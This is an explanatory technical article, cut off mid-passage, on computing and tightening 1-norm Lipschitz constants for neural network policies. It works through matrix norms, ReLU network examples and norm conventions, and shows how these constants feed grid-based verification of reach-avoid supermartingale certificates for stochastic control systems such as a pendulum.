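# Lipschitz constants in the 1-norm for verifying neural network policies, and how to bound them tightly

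## What is a Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm?

A Lipschitz constant limits how much a function's output can change per unit change in its input. Control engineers care about this limit because a neural network can control a physical system by reading its state at each moment and returning an action. For a pendulum, the state might be an angle and an angular velocity, and the action a torque at the pivot. If the angle shifts by a thousandth of a radian, the torque should not jump from full left to full right. Testing a few thousand states could miss such a jump between two of them. A small enough Lipschitz constant rules it out because the limit holds for every pair of states.

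The constant helps protect against bad sensors. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025), for example, derives guarantees against observation noise from the Lipschitz constant of a neural network controller. The constant is also used in verification. A computer can check a property at only finitely many states, and the constant extends the result to the states in between.

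The standard setting has two functions and a source of randomness. Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, write the state at step $t$ as a vector $x_t$ of $d$ numbers and the action as a vector $u_t$ of $m$ numbers. The policy $\pi$ maps a state to an action. The dynamics $f$ map a state, an action and a noise vector $\omega_t$ to the next state:

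$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t, \omega_t), \qquad u_t = \pi(x_t).$$

The noise $\omega$ could be a gust of wind, drawn again at every step from a fixed distribution. Substituting the policy into the dynamics gives the closed loop, the map $x \mapsto f(x, \pi(x), \omega)$ from one state to the next. Badings and colleagues compare two states with the same $\omega$, so their constant for $f$ only covers changes in the state and the action.

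### Norms and the definition

A norm assigns a length to a vector. For a vector $v$ with $n$ entries, the three common ones are

$$\|v\|_1 = \sum_i |v_i|, \qquad \|v\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i v_i^2}, \qquad \|v\|_\infty = \max_i |v_i|.$$

The vector $(3, -4)$ has 1-norm 7, 2-norm 5 and infinity-norm 4. The order is always the same, as *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* recalls: $\|v\|_\infty \le \|v\|_2 \le \|v\|_1 \le n\|v\|_\infty$. The distance between two states is the norm of their difference. In the 1-norm, moving one coordinate by 0.1 covers the same distance as moving two coordinates by 0.05 each. (For the pendulum this adds radians to radians per second, so the constants depend on the choice of units.)

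A number $L$ is a Lipschitz constant of a function $g$ in the 1-norm if

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_1 \le L\,\|x - x'\|_1 \quad \text{for all } x, x' \text{ in the domain.}$$

If $L$ satisfies this inequality, so does every larger number, so a function with one Lipschitz constant has infinitely many. The smallest is the exact constant, which equals the supremum of the ratio of output distance to input distance. Latorre, Rolland and Cevher (2020), in *Lipschitz constant estimation of Neural Networks via sparse polynomial optimization*, use "Lipschitz constant" only for this minimum, while Badings and colleagues use it for any valid $L$. The broader usage is convenient for verification, with "Lipschitz bound" meaning a computed number that is provably at least the exact constant.

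A proof can use a bound that is larger than the exact Lipschitz constant, though this may make the proof harder to complete, but it can't rely on a number that is too small. Sampling a million pairs of states and keeping the largest ratio always gives a number at or below the exact constant, so the result can't be relied on as an upper bound.

Not every function has a Lipschitz constant. A policy that applies torque $-1$ for negative angles and $+1$ otherwise has none. If two angles on either side of zero are 0.001 apart, their actions differ by 2, so the ratio of the change in action to the change in angle is 2000. This ratio grows without limit as the angles approach each other. Badings and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that both $f$ and $\pi$ are Lipschitz continuous, meaning that each has a finite Lipschitz constant.

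The constant also depends on the region. The function $x^2$ has exact constant 20 on $[-10, 10]$, because it is steepest at the ends. On $[-1, 1]$, its exact constant is 2. If the domain is $[-10, 10]$, 20 is the global constant and 2 is a local constant, valid only on $[-1, 1]$.

### For a matrix, the largest column sum

For a linear map $x \mapsto Ax$, the exact Lipschitz constant is the operator norm of $A$, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. In the 1-norm, this equals the largest sum of absolute values in any column of $A$.

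The proof has two halves. First, no vector stretches by more than this:

$$\|Ax\|_1 = \sum_i \Big|\sum_j A_{ij} x_j\Big| \le \sum_j \Big(\sum_i |A_{ij}|\Big)|x_j| \le \Big(\max_j \sum_i |A_{ij}|\Big)\,\|x\|_1.$$

The first inequality is the triangle inequality with the order of the sums swapped, and the second replaces every column sum with the largest one. Second, some vector stretches by exactly this much. If $x$ has a 1 in the position of the largest column and 0 elsewhere, then $\|x\|_1 = 1$ and $Ax$ is that column, whose 1-norm is its absolute sum. Badings and colleagues prove a more general version in which each coordinate has its own weight, and setting all weights to 1 gives the formula here.

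One of their examples uses the matrix

$$A_1 = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The column sums are $4 + 1 = 5$ and $1 + 1 = 2$, so $\|A_1\|_1 = 5$. An input change of $(1, 0)$ produces an output change of $(4, -1)$, of length 5. Splitting the same unit of change over both coordinates produces a smaller output change. The change $(\tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ produces $(2.5, -1)$, of length 3.5, and $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ produces $(1.5, 0)$, of length 1.5, because the minus signs cancel part of the movement. For any matrix, the largest output change for an input change of a given 1-norm can be reached by changing a single coordinate.

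The exact Lipschitz constant of $x \mapsto Ax + b$ equals that of $x \mapsto Ax$, because $b$ cancels in the difference between two outputs.

### For other functions, the largest Jacobian

A smooth function looks linear up close, and the matrix of that linear approximation is its Jacobian $J(x)$, with one row per output and one column per input. On a convex domain (one that contains the straight segment between any two of its points) the exact constant is the supremum of the operator norm of the Jacobian:

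$$L = \sup_x \|J(x)\|_1.$$

To see why nothing larger can occur, walk along the segment from $x$ to $x'$ and add up the changes:

$$g(x') - g(x) = \int_0^1 J\big(x + t(x' - x)\big)\,(x' - x)\,dt.$$

At each point on the line from $x$ to $x'$, the Jacobian stretches $x' - x$ by at most a factor of $L$, so the total change in the output has 1-norm at most $L\|x' - x\|_1$. No smaller constant works, because where the Jacobian's norm is largest, a tiny step in the direction it stretches most is stretched by almost exactly $L$.

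The Jacobian of a scalar function has a single row, the gradient. Each column holds one number, so the largest column sum is the largest absolute partial derivative. The function's 1-norm Lipschitz constant is therefore its steepest slope along any coordinate axis, anywhere in the domain.

Neural networks often have kinks, where no derivative exists. Latorre and colleagues state the gradient formula for differentiable scalar functions, which excludes networks with the common ReLU unit, $\max(0, z)$. Jordan and Dimakis (2020), in *Exactly Computing the Local Lipschitz Constant of ReLU networks*, extend it to functions with kinks and several outputs. At a kink, they replace the Jacobian with the set of limits of Jacobians at smooth points approaching the kink, together with all weighted averages of those limits. A weighted average of matrices never has a larger norm than the largest norm among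 them, so the supremum can be taken over the smooth points alone.

Software can still compute the wrong slope at a kink. Jordan and Dimakis write the identity function as $2x - \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. Its slope is 1 everywhere, but PyTorch computes 2 at zero because it sets the slope of ReLU there to 0. They also prove that such errors affect only a measure-zero set of ReLU networks, so they don't occur in a network with generic weights.

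Jordan and Dimakis state their theorem for an open set, but their proof follows the segment between two points, so the domain has to contain that segment. If the domain isn't convex, the Lipschitz constant can exceed the largest partial derivative. For example, suppose two parallel corridors of length 10 are separated by a wall of thickness 1 and joined at one end. A function can rise from 0 to 10 along the first corridor, stay flat around the bend, and rise from 10 to 20 along the second, with no partial derivative above 1. But two points facing each other across the wall at the far ends are 1 apart and their values differ by 20, so the constant is at least 20. A network accepts any input vector, so we can avoid this problem by taking the supremum over a box that encloses all the states. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026) also treat the domain of a network as convex in *Lipschitz Continuity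 in Deep Learning*.

### Putting functions together

Constants of parts give constants of the whole. If $h$ has constant $L_h$ and $g$ has constant $L_g$, then applying $h$ first and $g$ second gives

$$\|g(h(x)) - g(h(x'))\| \le L_g\|h(x) - h(x')\| \le L_g L_h\|x - x'\|,$$

so the product $L_g L_h$ is a Lipschitz constant of the composition. The norms have to match in the middle: the norm that measures the output of $h$ must also measure the input of $g$. For sums, the triangle inequality shows that $\alpha g + \beta h$ has constant $|\alpha|L_g + |\beta|L_h$.

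Both rules can give loose bounds. For example, the map from a number $x$ to the pair $(x, -x)$ has exact constant 2, and adding the two entries has exact constant 1, so the product rule gives 2 for the composition. But the composition is always zero, so its exact constant is 0. The rule multiplies the two worst cases and doesn't account for cancellation between them.

A third rule covers two functions $g$ and $h$ of the same input whose outputs are concatenated. Luo and colleagues prove it for general $p$-norms with $p$-th powers of the constants, and in the 1-norm the combined constant is the sum $L_g + L_h$. The rule applies to the closed loop because the dynamics take the state together with the action, $(x, \pi(x))$, and this pair has constant $1 + L_\pi$. On a convex domain, $1 + L_\pi$ is exact whenever $L_\pi$ is, because every column of the combined Jacobian consists of a single 1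 and a column of the policy's Jacobian.

### Feed-forward networks

A feed-forward network alternates affine maps with simple nonlinear functions. Starting from $x^0 = x$, it computes

$$x^k = R_k(A_k x^{k-1} + b_k), \qquad k = 1, \dots, n,$$

where $A_k$ is a weight matrix, $b_k$ a bias vector, and $R_k$ an activation function that acts on each entry separately. The policies in the experiments of Badings and colleagues have three hidden layers of 128 neurons each, hence four weight matrices.

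If the scalar activation $R$ never has slope above 1, applying it to every entry cannot increase a 1-norm distance:

$$\sum_i |R(x_i) - R(x'_i)| \le \sum_i |x_i - x'_i|.$$

The 1-norm is a sum over coordinates and the activation acts on each coordinate separately, so an activation that is 1-Lipschitz on each coordinate is also 1-Lipschitz in the 1-norm. By the composition rule, the product of the weight matrices' operator norms is then a valid, though usually loose, Lipschitz bound for the whole network.

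The condition on the slope fails for some popular activations. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (Luo, 2025) lists exact constants of 1 for ReLU, tanh and softplus, but about 1.1 for Swish and 1.13 for GELU. The bound for a network with three hidden GELU layers would need an extra factor of $1.13^3$, about 1.44. The sigmoid's exact constant is only 1/4, though Luo and colleagues point out that earlier literature reported 1. Using 1 still gives a valid bound, but one that is four times larger than necessary for each sigmoid layer, or 64 times larger over three hidden layers.

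Badings and colleagues use a network small enough to solve by hand, which combines the matrix $A_1$ above with $A_2 = (1\;\;2)$, zero biases and ReLU activations. The two hidden neurons compute $\max(0, 4x_1 - x_2)$ and $\max(0, -x_1 + x_2)$, and the output is the first plus twice the second. A ReLU on the output has no effect because this sum is never negative. Each hidden neuron is either on or off at a given input, and the activation pattern specifies which are on. The network is linear within each pattern, so its gradient there is constant.

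| Neurons on | Example input | Gradient | Largest absolute entry | 2-norm | Sum of absolute entries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| both | (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 2 | 2.24 | 3 |
| first only | (1, 0) | (4, −1) | 4 | 4.12 | 5 |
| second only | (0, 1) | (−2, 2) | 2 | 2.83 | 4 |
| neither | (−1, −2) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All four patterns occur, so the exact 1-norm constant over the whole plane is the largest number in the fourth column, 4. *What training reveals about neural network complexity* (2021) describes the same method for the 2-norm, where a ReLU network's constant is the length of its longest gradient over all linear regions. In this example the 2-norm constant is 4.12, and the infinity-norm constant, given by the last column, is 5.

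### Converting from other norms

Much of the software for bounding Lipschitz constants works in the 2-norm, and its results carry over at a price. Suppose $g$ has $m$ outputs and constant $L$ when the 2-norm measures both inputs and outputs. Then

$$\|g(x) - g(x')\|_1 \le \sqrt{m}\,\|g(x) - g(x')\|_2 \le \sqrt{m}\,L\,\|x - x'\|_2 \le \sqrt{m}\,L\,\|x - x'\|_1.$$

The first step uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the second uses the definition of $L$, and the third holds because the 2-norm never exceeds the 1-norm. So $\sqrt{m}\,L$ is a valid 1-norm constant. For a policy with a scalar output, such as a single torque, $m = 1$ and the constant is still $L$. For a map with four outputs, it is $2L$.

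A 2-norm constant is also a valid Lipschitz constant in the 1-norm, but it may not be tight. In the small network, the 2-norm constant of 4.12 is only 3% above the exact 1-norm value. For the sum $x_1 + \dots + x_d$, however, the 2-norm constant is $\sqrt{d}$ and the 1-norm constant is 1, so with 100 inputs the 2-norm constant is ten times too large. The gap is largest when the gradient is spread evenly over the coordinates and disappears when a single coordinate dominates.

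The same argument applies to an infinity-norm constant, with $m$ in place of $\sqrt{m}$. For a scalar function, an infinity-norm constant is again valid in the 1-norm but can be up to $d$ times too large.

### Which norm does the name refer to?

The phrase "infinity-norm Lipschitz constant" is ambiguous because the norm could measure either the change in the input or the size of the gradient. For a scalar function, these two readings give different constants. If the input change is measured in the 1-norm, the gradient must be measured in the infinity-norm, which is its largest entry in absolute value, and vice versa.

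Latorre and colleagues name the constant after the norm on the input, so their $\ell_\infty$-Lipschitz constant of a scalar network is the largest 1-norm of its gradient. In the small example, this is 5, while the 1-norm constant is 4. Jordan and Dimakis follow the same convention. *Efficient Proximal Mapping of the 1-path-norm of Shallow Networks* (2020) avoids ambiguity by stating both norms, the infinity-norm for inputs and the 1-norm for outputs. For a scalar network, the 1-norm of the output is its absolute value, so this constant is also the largest 1-norm of the gradient.

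*Computable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) uses the label $\ell^p$ for the operator norm of a gradient when inputs are measured in the $p$-norm. For $x_1 + x_2$, whose gradient is $(1, 1)$, this norm is $2^{1/q}$, where $1/p + 1/q = 1$, so it is 1 for $p = 1$ and 2 for $p = \infty$. The label is easy to misread as the ordinary vector $p$-norm of the gradient, which is 2 for $p = 1$ and 1 for $p = \infty$.

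For a scalar function, using an infinity-norm constant where a proof needs a 1-norm constant is safe but can give a looser bound. The reverse substitution invalidates the proof. For example, if both coordinates of $x_1 + x_2$ increase by 1, the input change has infinity-norm 1 and the output changes by 2, but the 1-norm constant of 1 would allow a change of only 1. To check which constant an unfamiliar paper uses, one can apply its definition to $x_1 + x_2$, which gives 1 for the 1-norm constant and 2 for the infinity-norm constant.

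## Why does verifying a policy need Lipschitz constants?

A proof about a policy has to cover every state the system could be in, but a computer can evaluate the policy at only finitely many. Lipschitz constants extend the proof to the states in between by bounding how much the policy's output can change from one state to another. Larger constants make the proof take more work, because the computer has to check states that lie closer together.

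### The reach-avoid problem

*Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-Avoid Guarantees* (Žikelić, Lechner and colleagues, 2023) looks for policies that bring a system to a target without passing through an unsafe region. Besides the dynamics $f$ and the policy $\pi$, the problem specifies an initial set of states $\mathcal{X}_0$, a target set $\mathcal{X}_T$, an unsafe set $\mathcal{X}_U$ and a probability $p$. The goal is to prove that from every initial state, with probability at least $p$, the system reaches the target set, with no time limit, without entering the unsafe set on the way.

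In one of their tasks, the policy should balance a pendulum upright. In the extended version of the paper, *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* (2022), the angle and the angular velocity both range from $-0.7$ to $0.7$. Both start between $-0.3$ and $0.3$, and the target is for both to be between $-0.2$ and $0.2$. A state is unsafe if the angle is between $0.6$ and $0.7$ and the velocity is zero or positive, because the pendulum is then leaning far over and isn't swinging back. The mirror images of these states are also unsafe.

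Simulation can only estimate the probability of success. It covers a finite number of starting points, every run has to end at some step, and the result holds only with some level of confidence. Other methods analyse a finite model of the system instead. Žikelić and colleagues point out that the model's error builds up with every step, so these methods only work up to a fixed time horizon.

### A certificate that falls on average

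Their alternative is to find a function $V$ that assigns a non-negative number to every state and satisfies three conditions:

- **Initial condition:** $V(x) \le 1$ at every initial state.
- **Safety condition:** $V(x) \ge \frac{1}{1-p}$ at every unsafe state.
- **Expected decrease condition:** there is an $\epsilon > 0$ such that $\mathbb{E}_\omega[V(f(x, \pi(x), \omega))] \le V(x) - \epsilon$ at every state outside the target where $V(x) < \frac{1}{1-p}$.

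A continuous function with these properties is a reach-avoid supermartingale. A supermartingale is a random sequence whose expected next value never exceeds its current value. Žikelić and colleagues list non-negativity as a fourth condition, but their certificate network always meets it because its last layer is a softplus, which only outputs positive numbers. The probability $p$ must be below 1 because $\frac{1}{1-p}$ is undefined at $p = 1$.

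Badings and colleagues give a short argument for why such a function proves the claim. The system runs from an initial state and stops at the first step $\sigma$ at which it is in the target or $V$ has reached $\frac{1}{1-p}$. Before that step, the expected decrease condition applies, so $V$ falls by at least $\epsilon$ per step on average. $V$ starts at or below 1 and can't become negative, so the expected number of steps before stopping is at most $1/\epsilon$. The run therefore stops with probability 1.

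When it stops, the expected value of $V$ is still at most 1. Take $p = 0.9$, which puts the threshold at 10. If more than a tenth of all runs stopped at a value of 10 or more, these runs alone would push the average above 1, because no run can have a negative value to make up for them. So at most a tenth of the runs stop there. The general form of this step is Markov's inequality:

$$\mathbb{P}\Big[V(x_\sigma) \ge \tfrac{1}{1-p}\Big] \le (1-p)\,\mathbb{E}[V(x_\sigma)] \le 1 - p.$$

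All other runs stop in the target. They can't have passed through an unsafe state, because $V$ stayed below $\frac{1}{1-p}$ throughout and is at least that large in every unsafe state.

In this argument, a run counts as a failure as soon as $V$ reaches the threshold, even if the system would have recovered and reached the target later, so the true probability of success can be higher than $p$. The $\epsilon$ forces progress toward the target. With $\epsilon = 0$, the system would still be unlikely to reach an unsafe state, but it could run forever without reaching the target.

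### From grid points to every state

The initial condition and the safety condition only involve $V$. A program can check them on a whole box of states at once with interval bound propagation, which pushes the box through the network layer by layer. The expected decrease condition is harder because it chains together the policy, the dynamics and the certificate, and then averages over the noise. In general there is no closed formula for this average, so even a single state takes some work. Badings and colleagues split the noise space into cells, compute an upper bound on $V$ for each cell, and weight these bounds by the probabilities of the cells:

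$$\mathbb{E}_\omega\big[V(f(x, \pi(x), \omega))\big] \le \sum_{C} \mathbb{P}(\omega \in C)\,\sup_{\omega \in C} V(f(x, \pi(x), \omega)).$$

Averaging over noise samples is simpler than the cell method, but a sample average can fall below the true expectation, so it can't guarantee an upper bound. The cell method goes back to *Stability Verification in Stochastic Control Systems via Neural Network Supermartingales* (Lechner, Žikelić and colleagues, 2021), which tested it at 100 random states of a pendulum and compared the bounds with averages over 1,000 sampled next states. The bounds were already tight with a modest number of noise cells.

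This handles one state, but there are infinitely many, so Badings and colleagues check a slightly stricter condition on a grid. They cover the state space with cubes, each centred on a grid point $\tilde{x}$. In $d$ dimensions, a cube extends $\tau/d$ from its centre in both directions along each axis, so the 1-norm distance from the centre to a corner is $d \cdot \tau/d = \tau$, which is the mesh size.

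If the same noise $\omega$ acts on the grid point $\tilde{x}$ and any other state $x$ in its cube, each step from the state to the certificate's next value multiplies the possible difference between the two by a Lipschitz constant. The last column uses made-up constants $L_\pi = 4$, $L_f = 1.2$ and $L_V = 40$, with a mesh size of 0.001.

| Quantity | Largest difference between $x$ and $\tilde{x}$ | Example |
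| --- | --- | --- |
| State | $\tau$ | 0.001 |
| Action | $L_\pi \tau$ | 0.004 |
| State and action together | $(1 + L_\pi)\tau$ | 0.005 |
| Next state | $L_f(1 + L_\pi)\tau$ | 0.006 |
| Certificate at the next state | $L_V L_f(1 + L_\pi)\tau$ | 0.24 |

The closed-loop constant is therefore

$$K = L_V L_f (L_\pi + 1),$$

which is 240 in the example. (The software of Badings and colleagues gets a somewhat smaller $K$ by using separate constants for changes in the state and in the action.)

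The bound $\tau K$ holds for every value of the noise, so it also holds for the average:

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega[V(f(x, \pi(x), \omega))] \le \mathbb{E}_\omega[V(f(\tilde{x}, \pi(\tilde{x}), \omega))] + \tau K.$$

Let $V_{\text{LB}}(\tilde{x})$ be a lower bound on $V$ over the whole cube, again from interval bound propagation. The verifier checks that

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega[V(f(\tilde{x}, \pi(\tilde{x}), \omega))] < V_{\text{LB}}(\tilde{x}) - \tau K.$$

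If this holds, the expected next value from $x$ is below $V_{\text{LB}}(\tilde{x})$, which is at most $V(x)$. So $V$ falls on average from every state in the cube. The proof also needs a single $\epsilon$ that works everywhere. Since the grid is finite, $\epsilon$ can be the smallest margin by which any grid point passes the check.

The verifier can skip a cube if it lies entirely inside the target, or if $V$ is at least $\frac{1}{1-p}$ on all of it. A cube that extends outside the target needs the check even when its grid point lies inside. The pseudocode of Žikelić and colleagues is looser than their theorem on this point, because it only tests grid points outside the target. The theorem requires the inequality at every grid point next to a cell that extends outside the target.

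Their version of the inequality also has a larger margin. It compares the expected next value with $V(\tilde{x})$ instead of a lower bound over the cube:

$$\mathbb{E}_\omega[V(f(\tilde{x}, \pi(\tilde{x}), \omega))] < V(\tilde{x}) - \tau\,(K + L_V).$$

In the expected decrease condition, moving from $\tilde{x}$ to $x$ can raise the expected next value by up to $\tau K$ and make the current value $V(x)$ lower than $V(\tilde{x})$ by up to $\tau L_V$. The extra $L_V$ covers this drop and raises the margin in the example from 0.24 to 0.28. Žikelić and colleagues use $K$ for the whole sum, $L_V(L_f(L_\pi + 1) + 1)$. Badings and colleagues left out the extra $L_V$ because interval bounds usually estimate the drop more tightly than a global Lipschitz constant does. Leaving it out makes their check slightly easier to pass.

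### What happens if a constant is wrong?

Suppose that $V$ falls by 0.05 on average at every grid point, that the correct $K$ is 8, and that $V$ varies so little within a cube that we can ignore the difference between $V$ and its lower bound. The check then passes for any mesh size below $0.05/8 = 0.00625$.

If the software reports $K = 4$ instead, a mesh size of 0.012 also passes, because the margin is only $0.012 \times 4 = 0.048$. But between grid points the expected next value can be higher by as much as $0.012 \times 8 = 0.096$. $V$ could therefore rise by 0.046 on average in some region, and the system might stay there or drift from there towards an unsafe state. The verifier would still report the probability $p$ as proved, but the proof would be invalid even if the claim happened to be true. Underestimating any one of $L_V$, $L_f$ or $L_\pi$ can cause the same problem, since $K$ is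 their product. An overestimate of another factor might compensate, but confirming this would require a valid bound on the underestimated factor.

If the software reports $K = 20$, the mesh size has to be below 0.0025. The verifier then does more work than necessary, but whatever it proves is still true. When time is limited, the extra work can make verification fail, because the algorithm of Žikelić and colleagues returns "Unknown" if it times out.

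### How many cells does the grid need?

Each cube has side $2\tau/d$. To cover a box of side $s$ in $d$ dimensions, the verifier needs about

$$\left(\frac{s\,d}{2\tau}\right)^d$$

of them. The dimension appears twice. It is the exponent, and it also makes each cube narrower, because the 1-norm adds up the deviations in all coordinates.

When $K$ falls by a factor of 2.5, the margin $\tau K$ stays the same with a mesh size 2.5 times larger, and the number of cells falls by a factor of $2.5^d$. For a box of side 2:

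| Dimensions | Cells at $\tau = 0.01$ | Cells at $\tau = 0.025$ | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 40,000 | 6,400 | about 6 times |
| 3 | 27 million | 1.7 million | about 16 times |
| 4 | 25.6 billion | 655 million | about 39 times |

Each of these cells needs its own bound on the expected next value, which takes one evaluation per noise cell. In practice the saving can be smaller than in the table, because a coarser grid also lowers $V_{\text{LB}}$. The saving also depends on which constant is tightened. A bound on $L_V$ that is 2.5 times tighter divides $K$ by 2.5. Tightening $L_\pi$ by the same factor, from 4 to 1.6, divides $K$ by only 1.9, because $L_\pi + 1$ falls from 5 to 2.6.

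There is a limit to how small $K$ can get. The certificate has to climb from at most 1 in the initial set to at least $\frac{1}{1-p}$ in the unsafe set, so, as Badings and colleagues note,

$$L_V \ge \frac{1}{\text{dist}(\mathcal{X}_0, \mathcal{X}_U)}\left(\frac{1}{1-p} - 1\right),$$

where the distance is the smallest 1-norm distance between the two sets. In the pendulum task this distance is 0.3, so $p = 0.9$ requires $L_V \ge 30$ and $p = 0.99$ requires $L_V \ge 330$.

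This also limits the mesh size for any network. At an initial state outside the target, $V$ is at most 1 and the expected next value is at least 0, so the check can pass only if $\tau K < 1$. With $L_f(L_\pi + 1) = 6$ as in the example above, a uniform grid for the pendulum needs at least about 64,000 cells at $p = 0.9$ and 7.7 million at $p = 0.99$. This rapid growth is why Badings and colleagues work with the logarithm of the certificate.

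The grid doesn't have to be uniform. Lechner and colleagues suggested uneven spacing to reduce computation, and Badings and colleagues implemented it. When a grid point fails the check, the Badings verifier tests whether the condition fails at the point itself. If so, no finer mesh can help and the certificate needs more training. Otherwise the verifier splits only the cube around that point. To choose the new mesh size, it takes roughly the average decrease of the certificate at the grid point, divides it by $K$, and multiplies by 0.8 because nearby points may need a finer mesh. A smaller $K$ therefore also means fewer and coarser splits.

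### The learner-verifier loop

Žikelić and colleagues train a reach-avoid supermartingale together with the neural network policy, rather than writing the supermartingale by hand.

The method starts with a policy trained by proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 in the target and $-1$ in the unsafe set. Then two programs take turns. The first, the learner, adjusts both networks by gradient descent. Its loss has one term for each of the three conditions, which is positive only where the current $V$ violates that condition, and another that penalises large Lipschitz constants. For the expected decrease condition, the learner averages over sampled noise and includes the margin $\tau K$ to help the certificate pass the check on the grid.

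The verifier then computes Lipschitz bounds for the two new networks, combines them with a constant for $f$ that the user supplies, and runs the checks. If a check fails, the loop adds the failing grid points to the training data and uses a finer grid in the next round. The loop ends when the certificate is verified or when it reaches the timeout, which was three hours in the experiments.

Sampling in the learner doesn't weaken the proof, because only the verifier decides whether a certificate is valid. But each round changes the weights of both networks, so the verifier has to recompute their Lipschitz bounds. A method that takes an hour to find a slightly better bound would therefore be of little use.

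Žikelić and colleagues tested the loop on the pendulum, on a linear system with two state variables and limited actions, and on a task in which an agent must avoid two obstacles. All networks had two hidden layers of 128 ReLU neurons. For comparison, they trained certificates that only prove that the system reaches the target, then calculated what these certificates imply about safety.

| Task | Reachability certificate, safety calculated afterwards | Reach-avoid supermartingale |
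| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear system | 83.4% | 93.3% |
| Pendulum | 47.9% | 92.1% |
| Collision avoidance | failed | 90.4% |

Each percentage is the highest $p$ that the method verified. Both methods use the same Lipschitz argument, so the table shows the benefit of training for safety and reachability together, not the effect of tighter constants.

A second experiment started from poorly trained policies, with 20 iterations of reinforcement learning instead of 100. When only the certificate could change, verification failed on all three tasks. When the policy could change too, the loop verified probabilities of 96.7% for the linear system and 80.9% for collision avoidance, but still failed on the pendulum. So the method often succeeds by changing the policy into one it can verify. The linear system ended up with a higher probability than in the first experiment, despite the worse starting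 policy, which suggests that differences of a few percentage points between runs aren't very meaningful.

After a successful run, the method can raise $p$ a little further. The extended version describes how to shift and scale $V$ so that its largest value on the initial set is 1 and its smallest value anywhere is 0. The smallest value of $V$ on the unsafe set then gives a new $p$. This new $p$ is proved only if the expected decrease condition holds at all states outside the target up to the new threshold, which may include states that the verifier skipped.

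### Where the method comes from

The reachability certificates in the comparison come from the earlier paper by Lechner and colleagues, which already has the grid, the constant and the loop. That paper's method was meant to prove stability, meaning that from any state the system reaches a given region with probability 1 and stays there. The paper assumes that the system can't leave the region, so it only has to prove that the system reaches it. Because there is no unsafe set or threshold, the certificate $V$, called a ranking supermartingale, only has to be non-negative and fall by at least $\epsilon$ on average at every state outside the region. The expected number of steps to reach the region from a state $x_0$ is then at most $V(x_0)/\epsilon$.

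Lechner and colleagues combined ranking supermartingales with neural Lyapunov functions. Chakarov and Sankaranarayanan had introduced ranking supermartingales in 2013 to prove that programs with random choices terminate. In control theory, researchers had trained neural networks as Lyapunov functions, which prove that a system without noise is stable because their value falls at every step. Some checked this condition on a grid, and others alternated between training and verification. With noise, $V$ only has to fall on average, so the verifier needs the bounds on expected values described above.

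The experiments covered a linear system and a pendulum, both with two state variables and fixed policies. The linear system needed a mesh size of 0.002, four rounds of the loop and 559 seconds. The pendulum needed a mesh size of 0.01, two rounds and 176 seconds. By the formula above, a square of side 1 that encloses the state space takes about 250,000 cells at the finer mesh and 10,000 at the coarser one. The linear system had about 25 times as many cells but took only about three times as long, so the grid probably did not yet account for most of the runtime. In four dimensions, a box of side 1 would take 1.6 billion cells even at the coarser mesh. Lechner and colleagues say this exponential growth limits their method.

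## How is the constant of the dynamics found, and why use the 1-norm?

The method in *Learning Control Policies for Stochastic Systems with Reach-avoid Guarantees* computes $L_V$ and $L_\pi$ from the two networks, but the user must supply $L_f$, the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. The dynamics are usually a formula from physics, and for simple systems the user can find the constant with a few lines of calculus.

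Holding the noise fixed makes the constant easier to find. In the linear benchmark of Badings and colleagues, the next state is $Ax + Bu + W\omega$. The term $W\omega$ cancels in the difference between two next states, so the strength of the noise doesn't affect $L_f$. The next state can even be discontinuous in the noise. Suppose $\omega$ determines, regardless of the state, whether a wheel slips in a given step. Then for each $\omega$ the wheel slips from both states or from neither, so $L_f$ can still be finite.

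### Separate constants for state and action

A single $L_f$ has to cover whichever input moves the next state more. Badings and colleagues replace it with two constants. $L_{f,x}$ bounds the effect of changing the state while the action stays fixed, and $L_{f,u}$ bounds the effect of changing the action while the state stays fixed. To combine them, go from $x$ to $x'$ in two moves: change the state but keep the old action, then switch to the new action. The triangle inequality gives

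$$\begin{aligned}
\|f(x,\pi(x),\omega) - f(x',\pi(x'),\omega)\|_1
&\le \|f(x,\pi(x),\omega) - f(x',\pi(x),\omega)\|_1 \\
&\quad + \|f(x',\pi(x),\omega) - f(x',\pi(x'),\omega)\|_1 \\
&\le L_{f,x}\|x-x'\|_1 + L_{f,u}\|\pi(x)-\pi(x')\|_1 \\
&\le (L_{f,x} + L_{f,u}L_\pi)\,\|x-x'\|_1.
\end{aligned}$$

The closed-loop constant becomes $K = L_V(L_{f,x} + L_{f,u}L_\pi)$. Changing only the state or only the action is a special case of changing both, so neither $L_{f,x}$ nor $L_{f,u}$ exceeds $L_f$, and $K$ is never larger than $L_V L_f(L_\pi + 1)$.

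How much splitting $L_f$ into $L_{f,x}$ and $L_{f,u}$ reduces the bound depends on the gap between those two constants. Each column of the Jacobian of $f$ corresponds to one state coordinate or one action coordinate, so on a convex domain the exact $L_f$ in the 1-norm is the larger of the exact $L_{f,x}$ and $L_{f,u}$. If the two are equal, splitting does not reduce the bound.

Splitting also makes the result independent of the action's units. Measuring a torque in units half as large doubles $L_\pi$ and halves $L_{f,u}$, so their product stays the same. The value of the unsplit formula depends on the unit chosen for the action, and its minimum over all such choices equals the value of the split formula.

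### Three systems by hand

The linear benchmark has two state variables and one action, with

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.045 \\ 0 & 0.9 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0.45 \\ 0.5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The columns of $A$ sum to 1 and 0.945, so $L_{f,x} = 1$. The single column of $B$ sums to 0.95, so $L_{f,u} = 0.95$.

For the pendulum, inserting the parameters of Badings and colleagues (a time step of 0.05, mass 0.15, length 0.5, gravity 10 and friction 0.1) gives the next velocity $v'$ and the next angle $\theta'$:

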